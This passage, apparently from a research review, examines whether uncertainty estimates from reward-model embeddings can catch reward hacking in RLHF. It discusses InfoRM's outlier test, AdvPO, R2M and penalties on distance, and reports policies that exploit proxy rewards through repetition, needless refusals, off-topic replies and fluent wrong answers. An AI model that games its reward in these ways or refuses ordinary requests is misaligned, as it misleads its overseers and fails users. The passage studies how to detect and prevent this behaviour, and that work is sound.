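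On news topics, the linear model matched fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like a kernel method. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the expansion to hold. Developers of reward models also choose learning rates for accuracy, so training could leave the linear regime even when a linear solution exists.

The thresholds are loose. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, an expansion that reaches 70 per cent passes. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

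None of the 14 tasks involved a reward model. The nearest equivalent is a set of runs on six of the tasks that used a new classification head on the final hidden state, as reward modelling does, instead of a prompt. In these runs, the linear model trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap had been only 3 points with a prompt. This happened even though the head started from the solution that head-only training finds, which should have helped the linear model. More data narrowed the gap, but the linear model did better with a prompt throughout.

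Even the successful tasks offer limited support for a last-layer error bar, because their linear model used the full gradient rather than the embedding alone. The test examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results do not show how well the linear model performs on unfamiliar text.

### Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

Developers can push fine-tuning towards linearity if it does not stay linear by itself. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the training loss equal to μ/2 times the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. They drop the penalty when it would work against a falling loss. Their results therefore describe training that was regularized towards linearity, and they point out that ordinary fine-tuning need not be close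 to linear.

For gradient descent on a squared loss, they prove that the distance the weights travel by time t is at most a constant times

(1 − exp(−μt))/μ.

Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to t. With μ = 10, the expression never exceeds 0.1. Another bound, on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearized counterpart, keeps growing with training time even under a strong penalty.

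The experiments train RoBERTa-base with LoRA, AdamW and a cross-entropy loss, so they fall outside the theorem's conditions. The next table shows results for judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and for classifying sentiment. Weight change is the distance between the starting and fine-tuned weights, and output gap is the distance between the fine-tuned and linearized models' predictions.

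| Task | Penalty μ | Weight change | Output gap | Accuracy of fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that good solutions exist close to the pretrained weights. But the penalty reduced weight change far more than it reduced departures from linearity. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the weight change by 87 per cent and the output gap by 17 per cent. A penalty of 0.5 cut the weight change by 72 per cent, but the output gap rose. Small weight changes are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has trained linearly.

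Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also studied classification, not reward models. Developers could add the same penalty to reward training, and the neural-tangent argument would then be more likely to apply, provided the true reward is linear in the gradient features.

### Frozen and fine-tuned reward models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) directly compare reward models with frozen and fine-tuned embeddings in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They started from Gemma 2B, a small instruction-tuned language model, and trained on up to 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. One reward model kept the backbone frozen and trained only a head. Another also trained the backbone, using LoRA. A third, called GRM, trained the backbone too but added a loss that preserves its ability to generate text.

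Each model was tested on how often it ranked the preferred response higher, first on held-out comparisons from the same collection and then on two datasets with different prompts and responses. These were HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

| Training comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
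|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

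(The GRM rows for 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons are for the version that Yang and colleagues adopted as their default.)

The frozen model hardly benefited from more data. Going from 8,000 to 400,000 comparisons should cut head error by a factor of about seven, so accuracy should have risen noticeably if head error had been the main problem. On familiar data, the frozen model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while the fine-tuned model's rose by 6. We would expect this if the pretrained embedding leaves out much of what determines people's choices, or does not make it accessible.

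A more flexible head doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues describe the frozen model's head as nonlinear, although an appendix describes all the baselines' heads as linear. If the head was nonlinear, the case for fixed features is weaker, because even a nonlinear function of the embedding reached only 64 per cent.

The head trained alone may have been undertrained, since Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model and such a head may need a larger one. But with the same batch size and two passes through the data, the run on 400,000 comparisons took 50 times as many steps as the run on 8,000 and was only slightly more accurate, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Model size is a more serious limitation, since a two-billion-parameter backbone may encode much less about response quality than a larger one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025),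 in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, cite earlier work in which reward models with a frozen backbone performed competitively.

### When fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

With only 8,000 comparisons, the frozen model beat the fine-tuned one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment and matched it on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues see this as the effect that Kumar and colleagues described in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). When training starts with a random head, the backbone changes while the head is learning. These changes suit the training examples but can damage features that matter for other inputs. Kumar and colleagues explained the problem theoretically and demonstrated it in computer vision.

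For these reward models, the advantage of freezing disappeared as the data grew. At 40,000 comparisons, the fine-tuned model beat the frozen one by 1 or 2 points on both shifted datasets, and at 400,000 it led by 7 on HHH-Alignment. Distortion may still have reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy. At the largest data size, GRM scored 6.4 points higher than the fine-tuned model on HHH-Alignment, but only 1.1 points higher on familiar data.

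GRM keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head, and both take the same hidden state as input. The default version adds a loss that trains the model to assign high probability to the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.01 against 0.99 for the preference loss. The backbone can adapt to preferences but must keep the information it needs to generate text. The gains on unfamiliar data are consistent with less distortion, but they could also come partly from the added loss, which gives the backbone a second way to learn from the preferred responses.

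Averaging three fine-tuned reward models, each trained on 400,000 comparisons and differing only in random seed, raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4 to 76.8 per cent. Averaging can remove only errors that differ between runs, so some of a single model's error on shifted data came from its seed. An error bar that treats one trained embedding as fixed omits this variation between seeds.

The difference between embeddings also affects optimization. Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to select the best of up to 405 responses per prompt. With proxies built on Mistral 7B, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 under GRM and by 0.5 under the ordinary fine-tuned proxy. Under the ordinary proxy, the gold reward stopped improving or fell at high divergences while the proxy score kept rising. In reinforcement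 learning without a KL penalty, the gold reward began to fall early in training under the ordinary proxies but rose along with the proxy score under GRM. Both kinds of proxy learned from the same comparisons, so the training data cannot explain the difference.

Once the backbone has trained, a linear head seems to be enough. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, Yang and colleagues compared versions of GRM with a linear head and with a head containing a hidden layer:

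| Backbone | Training comparisons | Linear head | Nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | 79.5% | 77.6% |

The linear version also used a smaller weight on the text-generation loss, so the head was not the only difference. Still, the results give no sign that a trained embedding needs a nonlinear head to rank these responses. This supports a linear reward model, but the embedding depends on the preference data, so Zhu and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it.

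### Refitting only the last layer

Defenders of fixed features can also cite work on image classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that had learned to rely on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird. They froze all but the last layer of each network and refitted that layer on a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. This removed much of the reliance on the cue, so the networks must have encoded the bird as well as the background.

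In the citation example, this corresponds to an embedding that stores both citation (f) and correctness (c), with a head that puts too much weight on f. A modest number of comparisons between correct and wrong answers that all cite sources would fix the head without changing the backbone. The result is consistent with a wide error bar before those comparisons are collected, and it does not help if the embedding has lost c.

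The backbone of Yang and colleagues' frozen model had never trained on preferences, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier refitted networks that were already trained on the task. The closest equivalent for RLHF would be to fine-tune a reward model, freeze it and refit the head on comparisons that separate the relevant features. Yang and colleagues did not try this, so refitting a fine-tuned model's head could still work despite the low accuracies they found for frozen features.

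### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues ask whether scoring the hidden state with a linear head generalizes better than scoring the tokens. They compare the usual reward model, which they call explicit, with an implicit one that has no reward head and scores a response by β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the language model after training on preferences. Both can use the same starting model, data and Bradley-Terry loss.

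The theory assumes that the hidden states are frozen, so only the head contributes to the tangent kernel. When the explicit reward model trains on a chosen response c and a rejected response d, its score for any other response rises if that response's embedding is more closely aligned with c's than with d's. The score of a paraphrase of c therefore rises if its embedding is close to c's. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share, so training can lower the score of a paraphrase of c.

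Razin and colleagues prove a sharper result for one-token training responses. Given enough training, the explicit model ranks a new pair correctly whenever the widest-margin linear separator of the training embeddings does. The implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50 per cent. The explicit model's guarantee relies on the separator also working on new responses, which is much the same linearity assumption that Zhu and colleagues make.

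The experiments testing this prediction used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, with four chosen responses expressing agreement and four rejected ones expressing disagreement. Training updated all the weights. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100 per cent accurate and the implicit models about 2 per cent accurate, averaged over four language models and three seeds. The separator also ranked all the paraphrases correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent of them for base models. For this simple distinction, the theory, which assumes a frozen embedding, correctly predicted the results of full training.

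Agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, so the more realistic tests matter more. Razin and colleagues trained six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The explicit models, which use a linear head on the hidden state, again handled the new wording better than the implicit ones, although they too lost accuracy. That advantage did not extend to new subject matter such as mathematics and code, where the implicit models did as well or better.

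Paraphrasing is also a weak test for representation error. A wrong answer that cites a source is still wrong and still cites a source after rewording, so a reward model that stores only f would rank every such paraphrase as it ranked the original, and would pass. Paraphrase tests do not cover the dangerous case, in which correctness changes but the embedding does not.

Fine-tuning can let a linear head detect quite strict properties of a response. In another of their experiments, each prompt described a graph. The chosen response listed the graph's points in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point once, and the rejected response did not. An explicit reward model built on the one-billion-parameter Pythia ranked 98.0 per cent of new pairs correctly. The new pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the result shows that fine-tuning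 can produce a useful embedding, but not whether that embedding stays useful under policy optimization.

### Linear value estimates in offline reinforcement learning

The most striking failures of linear models on learned features come from offline reinforcement learning. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on six standard control tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk, and used the last hidden layer of each trained value network as fixed features. The network's own final layer computed values from these features, so a linear head should be able to express the final policy's value at least approximately.

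They then tried to estimate that policy's value from stored data. Each dataset contained one million samples from the policy itself, and some also contained samples from a policy that acted at random. The table shows the typical error of one estimator, least-squares temporal difference learning, on two tasks where the true values average about 321 and 337.

| Random samples added | Error on Hopper | Error on Walker2d |
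|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The million relevant samples stayed in the dataset throughout, and adding samples can only shrink an uncertainty width computed from the plain sum of feature products. Yet the error grew almost eightfold on Hopper and fivefold on Walker2d. Wang and colleagues had also chosen the regularization strength that gave the lowest true error, which nobody could do in practice.

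A second estimator, fitted Q-iteration, did worse when the added data came from weaker policies. Wang and colleagues found that its error was smaller than the true difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one in only 5 of 24 cases. In 9 cases, the error exceeded 1,000.

Much of this instability comes from predicting rewards over a long horizon. Fitted Q-iteration fits the head repeatedly, and each time the target for a state is the observed reward plus a discounted prediction for the next state, made with the previous head. If d_t is the error in the head after round t, Wang and colleagues' analysis amounts to

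d_t = γL·d_(t−1) + u,

where γ is the discount factor, u is the error from a single regression, and the matrix L describes how an error at the next state feeds back into the fit. If γL stretches an error by 10 per cent each round, 100 rounds multiply it by almost 14,000.

Even with perfect features, the error can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. It did so in a simulation with 100 features, 200 data points, no noise and a value exactly linear in the features. If those 200 points had been labeled with their true values, a single regression would have recovered the weights almost exactly.

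A reward model that scores a whole response once has no next state, so γ is in effect zero and only u remains. The exponential growth therefore doesn't apply to the reward models in the standard RLHF pipeline, and the figures above 1,000 don't show how wrong their scores might be. The growth could occur again in a model that scored each step of a response partly from its own prediction for the next step.

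Extra data can also do harm without a long horizon. Wang and colleagues' features came from a network trained to predict the value of one policy, and they may represent that value poorly in the states a random policy visits. A single head fitted to both kinds of state is then a compromise. The experiments do not separate this effect from the compounding of errors, but the length example shows it in a single step. If developers use least squares to fit one weight on length to equal numbers of comparisons among responses of up to 100 words (best weight 0.9) and among responses of 800 to 1,000 words (best weight −0.8), the fitted weight is about −0.46. The added comparisons narrow the error bar for short responses, but the model now ranks every pair of short responses in the wrong order.

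## Where optimized policies land in embedding space

An uncertainty width can restrain a policy only if the responses that fool the reward model lie in directions the comparisons covered poorly. Researchers have measured how far policies move during training, but mostly in quantities other than the one used to compute the width. These measurements show that some overoptimized responses end up far from ordinary ones, but not how many bad responses stay close.

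### Distance in text

A policy's distribution over text can move very far from the reference policy's. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in which the average density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) exceeds exp(25), or about 7 × 10¹⁰, during RLHF. Ye, Xiong and colleagues also used one Google chat model, Gemma 7B, to write training data for another, Gemma 2B. The average KL divergence between the two on 15,000 prompts was 456.4, so the probabilities they assign typically differ by a factor of about 10¹⁹⁸.

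From these figures, Ye and colleagues infer that the coverage coefficient in their theorem "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". But density ratios only set an upper limit on that coefficient, which can be far lower. Like Zhan and colleagues' coefficient, it is a maximum over candidate functions, which here predict preferences directly, without assuming that a reward exists.

The gap is easy to see with linear features. Suppose both responses in every comparison come from π_ref. Let m be the average embedding under the policy π minus the average under π_ref, and let Σ be the covariance of the differences between compared embeddings. Let A be the density ratio averaged over the responses that π writes. Then

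m′Σ⁻¹m ≤ (A − 1)/2.

The left side is the square of the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' bound, leaving out λ. The inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, because the shift along any direction equals the average, under π_ref, of (density ratio − 1) × (the embedding's deviation from its mean along that direction).

With A = exp(25), the right side is about 3.6 × 10¹⁰, so the inequality rules out almost nothing. The bound is much tighter if the embeddings follow a normal distribution and training moves its mean by D standard deviations without changing its spread. The average density ratio between the two distributions of embeddings is then exp(D²), which cannot exceed the same ratio between the texts. If the ratio between the texts is exp(25), the mean can move by at most five standard deviations, and m′Σ⁻¹m is at most 12.5. The mean might not move at all if the policy changed only wording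 that the embedding ignores.

The inequality is more informative when the density ratio A is small. Suppose the reference policy refuses 1 per cent of requests, training raises this to 100 per cent, and the embedding records only whether a response is a refusal. If the probabilities of different refusals keep their proportions, A is 100. The average embedding moves by 0.99, Σ is 0.0198, and m′Σ⁻¹m is 49.5, which equals the inequality's limit. If a policy's distribution over text stays close to the reference policy's, its average embedding cannot move far beyond what comparisons of the reference policy's responses cover, provided there are enough comparisons.

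### Compressing the embedding

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures distance directly in an embedding, but not the usual one. Its reward model, InfoRM, adds a narrow layer between the backbone and the reward. A linear layer converts the final hidden state into K means and K standard deviations, where K is 128 or 256. The model adds random noise with those standard deviations to the means to produce a vector s, and a small neural network, the decoder g, converts s into a reward.

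For a chosen response c and a rejected response d, training maximizes

log σ(g(s_c) − g(s_d)) − β(KL_c + KL_d).

Each KL term measures how far the distribution of s for that response is from a standard normal. A coordinate that ignores the response has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it adds no penalty. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by β = 0.1, the value that worked best. This creates an information bottleneck, in which training keeps information about a response only if it improves predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

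The bottleneck should remove irrelevant cues, but it could also make feature collapse worse. In the citation example, this objective doesn't reward keeping correctness separate from citation. Results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions, are somewhat reassuring. InfoRM scored 0.6 to 6.2 percentage points higher than a standard reward model on each of four backbones, but neither kind of model did well, and the best score was 54.5 per cent.

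### Hacked responses as outliers

The InfoRM experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on example conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and then ran reinforcement learning. They embedded responses from the supervised model, the one that existed before reinforcement learning, and computed their mean μ and covariance S. For any other response, they measured

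D(s) = √((s − μ)′S⁻¹(s − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations. It has the same form as the uncertainty width, except that S comes from the supervised model's responses instead of the preference pairs.

GPT-4 classified the optimized policy's responses as hacked or not, following instructions that listed three signs of reward hacking: severe repetition, refusing an ordinary request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. Across all four models and 15 datasets, hacked responses had much larger distances than the policy's other responses, which stayed close to the supervised model's responses. The paper shows these results in distribution plots and two-dimensional maps.

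In a test with Llama 2 on the AlpacaFarm dataset of general instructions, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the others. Euclidean distances overlapped heavily between hacked and other responses, and cosine distances were close to zero for every group. This suggests that hacked responses differ from ordinary ones in directions where ordinary responses vary little. If ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a step of 1 along the second axis is small in Euclidean terms but equals ten standard deviations.

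Comparisons between ordinary responses also contain little information about such directions, so a width computed from those comparisons would probably be large for many hacked responses. Defenders of feature coverage need this to be true, and it is the paper's best evidence for their position.

However, all three of GPT-4's signs are easy to spot. A fluent, relevant answer with a factual error has none of them, so it would normally count as an unhacked response, and those landed close to the supervised model's. The results therefore show that repetitive, evasive and irrelevant responses are outliers in this embedding, but not that bad responses in general are.

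It also matters which reward model the policy was trained against. In the comparison of methods on Llama 2, the policy with the most pronounced outliers was trained against a standard reward model, but the researchers embedded its responses with InfoRM. Nothing in that training favoured responses with typical InfoRM embeddings. An embedding from a second reward model may reveal errors that don't show up in the embedding of the one used for training.

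When the policy trained against InfoRM itself, outliers largely disappeared on prompts about helpfulness. On prompts about harmlessness, a small deviation remained, and the policy's win rate against the supervised model fell late in training. This smaller effect matters more for an uncertainty width because the score and the embedding come from the same reward model. It suggests that some overoptimization is detectable in the embedding the policy is exploiting.

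### Testing for outliers

InfoRM turns distance into a warning signal by assuming that the supervised model's embeddings are normally distributed. The squared distance of a new response drawn from the same distribution then follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has dimensions. With 128 dimensions, a typical distance is about 11.3, and 1 per cent of responses lie beyond about 13.0. Responses beyond that threshold count as outliers, and their share of a policy's responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

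MOP stayed low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply later as policies began to produce outliers. On Llama 2, the researchers used MOP to decide when to stop training against a standard reward model. On two datasets, the resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons without seeing the distances, so the win rates are partly independent evidence that MOP is useful.

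The threshold is only about 15 per cent above the typical distance. If the true standard deviations were 15 per cent larger than the estimated ones, about half of the supervised model's own responses would count as outliers. The test therefore depends heavily on the shape and estimated spread of the distribution.

The researchers bring the distribution closer to normal by keeping only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid. Discarding the most distant samples also lowers the estimated spread, so some ordinary responses may look more unusual than they are. Before the test, the researchers also apply a locality-preserving mapping, which they say makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. These steps may improve a detector, but with them a significance level of 0.01 may not give a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They also make MOP differ further from the feature coverage in the theorems,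 which uses the unprocessed embedding.

### Outliers in a standard reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* found no such pattern in a standard reward model's embedding, where outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacking. The paper concludes that its penalty and outlier test apply only to InfoRM's embedding. If that is right, it is a problem for methods such as AdvPO, which compute uncertainty from a standard reward model's embedding.

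The evidence for this negative result is weak because it rests on a visualization. The paper uses t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together in two dimensions, but the larger distances it shows can be misleading. t-SNE usually starts from Euclidean distances, which failed to separate hacked responses even in InfoRM's embedding. A standard embedding could contain a similar separation along low-variance directions that the map does not show. Finding it would take a large sample, because the covariance of a 4,096-dimensional embedding can be inverted only with more than 4,096 responses.

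The visualization also highlights only one of two possible failures, outliers that are not hacked. A method that penalized these false alarms would be too cautious and might avoid some good responses. The sceptic's argument concerns the other failure, hacked responses that are not outliers and so escape the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also report that AdvPO's uncertainty rises with the gap between proxy and gold reward, which suggests that a standard embedding has some use for this purpose.

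### A penalty on distance

The InfoRM researchers also use the distance during training, in a method they call IBL. The policy maximizes the average of

r(x,y) − γ·D(s),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table gives GPT-4's judgments when IBL competed against InfoRM without a penalty and against InfoRM with a KL penalty. Each cell shows the percentage of wins and losses for IBL, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

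| Model | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness | KL penalty, helpfulness | KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

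Compared with no penalty, IBL helped most on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking. In a separate run with fewer harmlessness prompts, and so less hacking, this advantage shrank to 28.5 per cent wins against 19.8 per cent losses. Compared with the KL penalty, IBL helped most on helpfulness, probably because good answers on those prompts required text that the supervised model rarely wrote but whose embeddings were still ordinary. The KL penalty discouraged such text, while IBL's distance penalty did not.

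These comparisons do not depend on the outlier test. Low MOP under IBL is weaker evidence, because the penalty directly reduces the distance that MOP measures.

### Does the penalty amount to pessimism?

The paper's appendix argues that IBL is equivalent to pessimism. It assumes that the reward is linear in the output of a fixed encoder and starts from the usual bound on the error in the linear head, which uses the matrix of differences between compared embeddings. It then replaces that matrix with twice the corresponding matrix for the supervised model's responses. The least favourable head within the bound lowers a response's reward by a multiple of the Mahalanobis length of its embedding. This length becomes D(s) when it is measured from the average supervised embedding instead of from zero.

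InfoRM does not meet the first assumption, because its decoder is a multilayer network, so the reward need not be linear in s, and its encoder trains on the same comparisons as the decoder. A first-order error bar for the decoder would use the gradient of the reward with respect to the decoder's weights, which generally differs from s. The success of IBL is therefore evidence that its penalty is useful, but only indirect evidence about the theorem.

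Replacing the matrix requires the two responses in a comparison to be independent draws from the supervised model, with embeddings that average zero. Two answers to the same prompt are not independent in this sense, because they share a subject. Suppose the embedding has a total variance of 1 along some direction, and the prompt accounts for 90 per cent of it. The difference between two answers to the same prompt then has variance 0.2, but the proof uses 2, which makes the error bar too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The compared responses in these experiments also came from Anthropic's models, not from the supervised models whose responses define S.

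The IBL proof also changes the order of two steps. Zhu and colleagues choose one least favourable head for the whole policy, whereas the IBL proof uses a separate one for each response and equates the two results. The second result can be lower than the first but never higher, so it is still a valid lower estimate under the other assumptions.

A policy identical to the supervised model has the same average embedding, so pessimism for the whole policy imposes no penalty. IBL penalizes individual responses, whose average Mahalanobis distance is about 11.3 in 128 dimensions, so the same policy receives a penalty of about 1.1 with γ = 0.1. The policy can reduce this penalty by producing more typical responses, with embeddings closer to the mean. This makes IBL stricter than pessimism for the whole policy, and it may also discourage variety.

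### Shifts in the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, measured how the hidden states of the policy, not the reward model, changed during policy training. They passed the same prompt and response through a Llama 3 8B policy at training steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. The last-layer hidden states, averaged over tokens, differed markedly between steps.

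Since the text was the same each time, the change came entirely from the policy's weights. A frozen reward model would have given the text the same embedding at all four steps. The experiment shows that the policy's representation of a text changes during training, but not that the policy's new responses land in an unfamiliar part of the reward model's embedding space.

The researchers also compared different responses with each other. They sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts by hand, taking eight overoptimized and eight normal responses for each prompt. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 among overoptimized responses, 0.75 among normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. The two groups can therefore be told apart by a language model's hidden states, which supports the reply from rich embeddings.

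A reward model with a related backbone might preserve the distinction. In a sample of 300 pairs of texts, pairs with more similar hidden states in the original Llama 3 model tended to get closer scores from a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. But reward training could have shrunk the distinction, and the reward model's embedding comes from the last token instead of an average over tokens. The selected responses may also have been unusually clear cases, such as the apologies that one policy learned to repeat because the reward model scored them highly.

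Huang, Xia and colleagues use these hidden states in a method called R2M. An added attention layer combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's embedding and passes the result to the reward head. After each policy update, they retrain the attention layer and the head while keeping the reward model's backbone frozen. The table compares this method with a fixed reward model and with retraining only the head. Dialogue results are length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, and summarization results are win rates for Pythia 2.8B.

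| Reward model | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retrained head only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise reduced the dialogue result to 25.4 per cent, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. The hidden states appear to contain useful information that retraining the head on the existing embedding did not use. On summarization, retraining only the head made the policy worse.

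R2M learns from the responses with the highest and lowest current scores, without new human judgments. If the top response scored highest because of an error, training reinforces the error. R2M may help the reward model separate responses to a prompt, but it doesn't independently check whether the preferred response is better. The dialogue policies also moved further from their starting points in KL divergence under R2M while their win rates improved, another sign that distance in text is a poor measure of harm.

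### Three places a response can land

Distance in text and distance in the embedding need to be kept apart, because the KL penalty acts on one and the uncertainty width on the other:

| Position relative to the data | Example | KL penalty | Uncertainty width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in text, far in the embedding | A page that repeats one sentence | Strong restraint | Wide |
| Far in text, near in the embedding | A sound answer in an unfamiliar style | Strong restraint | Narrow |
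| Near in text, near in the embedding | A familiar kind of answer with one wrong figure | Weak restraint | Narrow |

The table omits responses that are near in text but far in the embedding, because the density-ratio inequality limits how far a policy can move that way.

The repetitive and evasive responses in the InfoRM experiments are mostly far from ordinary responses in the embedding space, and probably also in their text. Feature coverage can help here if its matrix reflects the differences between the compared responses.

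A response that is far in text but near in the embedding may be what developers want, because it has familiar qualities in new wording. A KL penalty would needlessly discourage such a response. IBL's large advantage over the KL penalty on helpfulness is consistent with this explanation. But the policy might also produce strange text that happens to have the same embedding as a good answer. The KL penalty would discourage that text, while a distance penalty in the embedding would not, so replacing the KL penalty with the distance penalty gives up some protection.

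When a bad response is near in both respects, neither restraint does much to prevent it. In the citation example, wrong answers with citations became dominant at a KL divergence of only about 4.2. To find out how common such responses are, researchers would have to check optimized responses for correctness, then measure how far the wrong ones lie from the compared responses in the embedding of the reward model that the policy optimized.

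## Whether distance in embedding space predicts reward error

Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty width on the embedding of the reward model that the policy was optimizing. The width rose as the proxy and gold rewards diverged, and policies trained with AdvPO beat ordinary ones in human-assisted comparisons. A later test by other researchers gave mixed results. Neither experiment shows that the width can identify the wrong responses among those a policy writes at one time. Work on ensembles of reward models also suggests that a width computed from one embedding misses part of the error.

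### How AdvPO uses the width

Let g be the difference that AdvPO penalizes, the policy's average embedding minus that of the reference responses. Zhang and colleagues show that the least favourable head within the radius b is

θ̂ − b·M_D⁻¹g / √(g′M_D⁻¹g),

where M_D is their matrix of embeddings from the preference data. AdvPO scores responses with this head and recomputes it as the policy moves. The correction is largest along directions in which the policy has moved and the data vary little.

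In the earlier two-axis example, the estimated weights were 1.0 and 1.2, and the comparisons covered axis 2 poorly. If a policy has moved one unit along each axis and the radius is 2, the same formula with that example's matrix lowers the weights to 0.99 and 0.57, so axis 1 now offers the larger gain.

### Width and the gap between proxy and gold reward

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets: Anthropic HH (dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). For each, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and used it to relabel half of the comparisons, randomly mislabelling 30 per cent of the pairs. They then trained 7-billion-parameter proxy models on these labels, which reached validation accuracies of 0.69 on HH and 0.76 on TL;DR.

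They then trained policies against the proxies for 1,500 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used no KL penalty, to provoke the most severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps they logged samples and computed the proxy reward, the gold reward and the width. On both datasets, the width rose with the gap between the two rewards. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models followed the gap less closely, especially on TL;DR, and using five such models did not fix this.

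Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process on the same embeddings, fitted to 2,000 training examples. On HH, its uncertainty behaved much like the last-layer width. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. This was their main reason for preferring the last-layer width. The result also shows that an uncertainty measure can rise because the policy has moved, before the reward becomes less accurate.

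With AdvPO instead of plain PPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. The width also remained stable, but this is weaker evidence because AdvPO penalizes the width directly.

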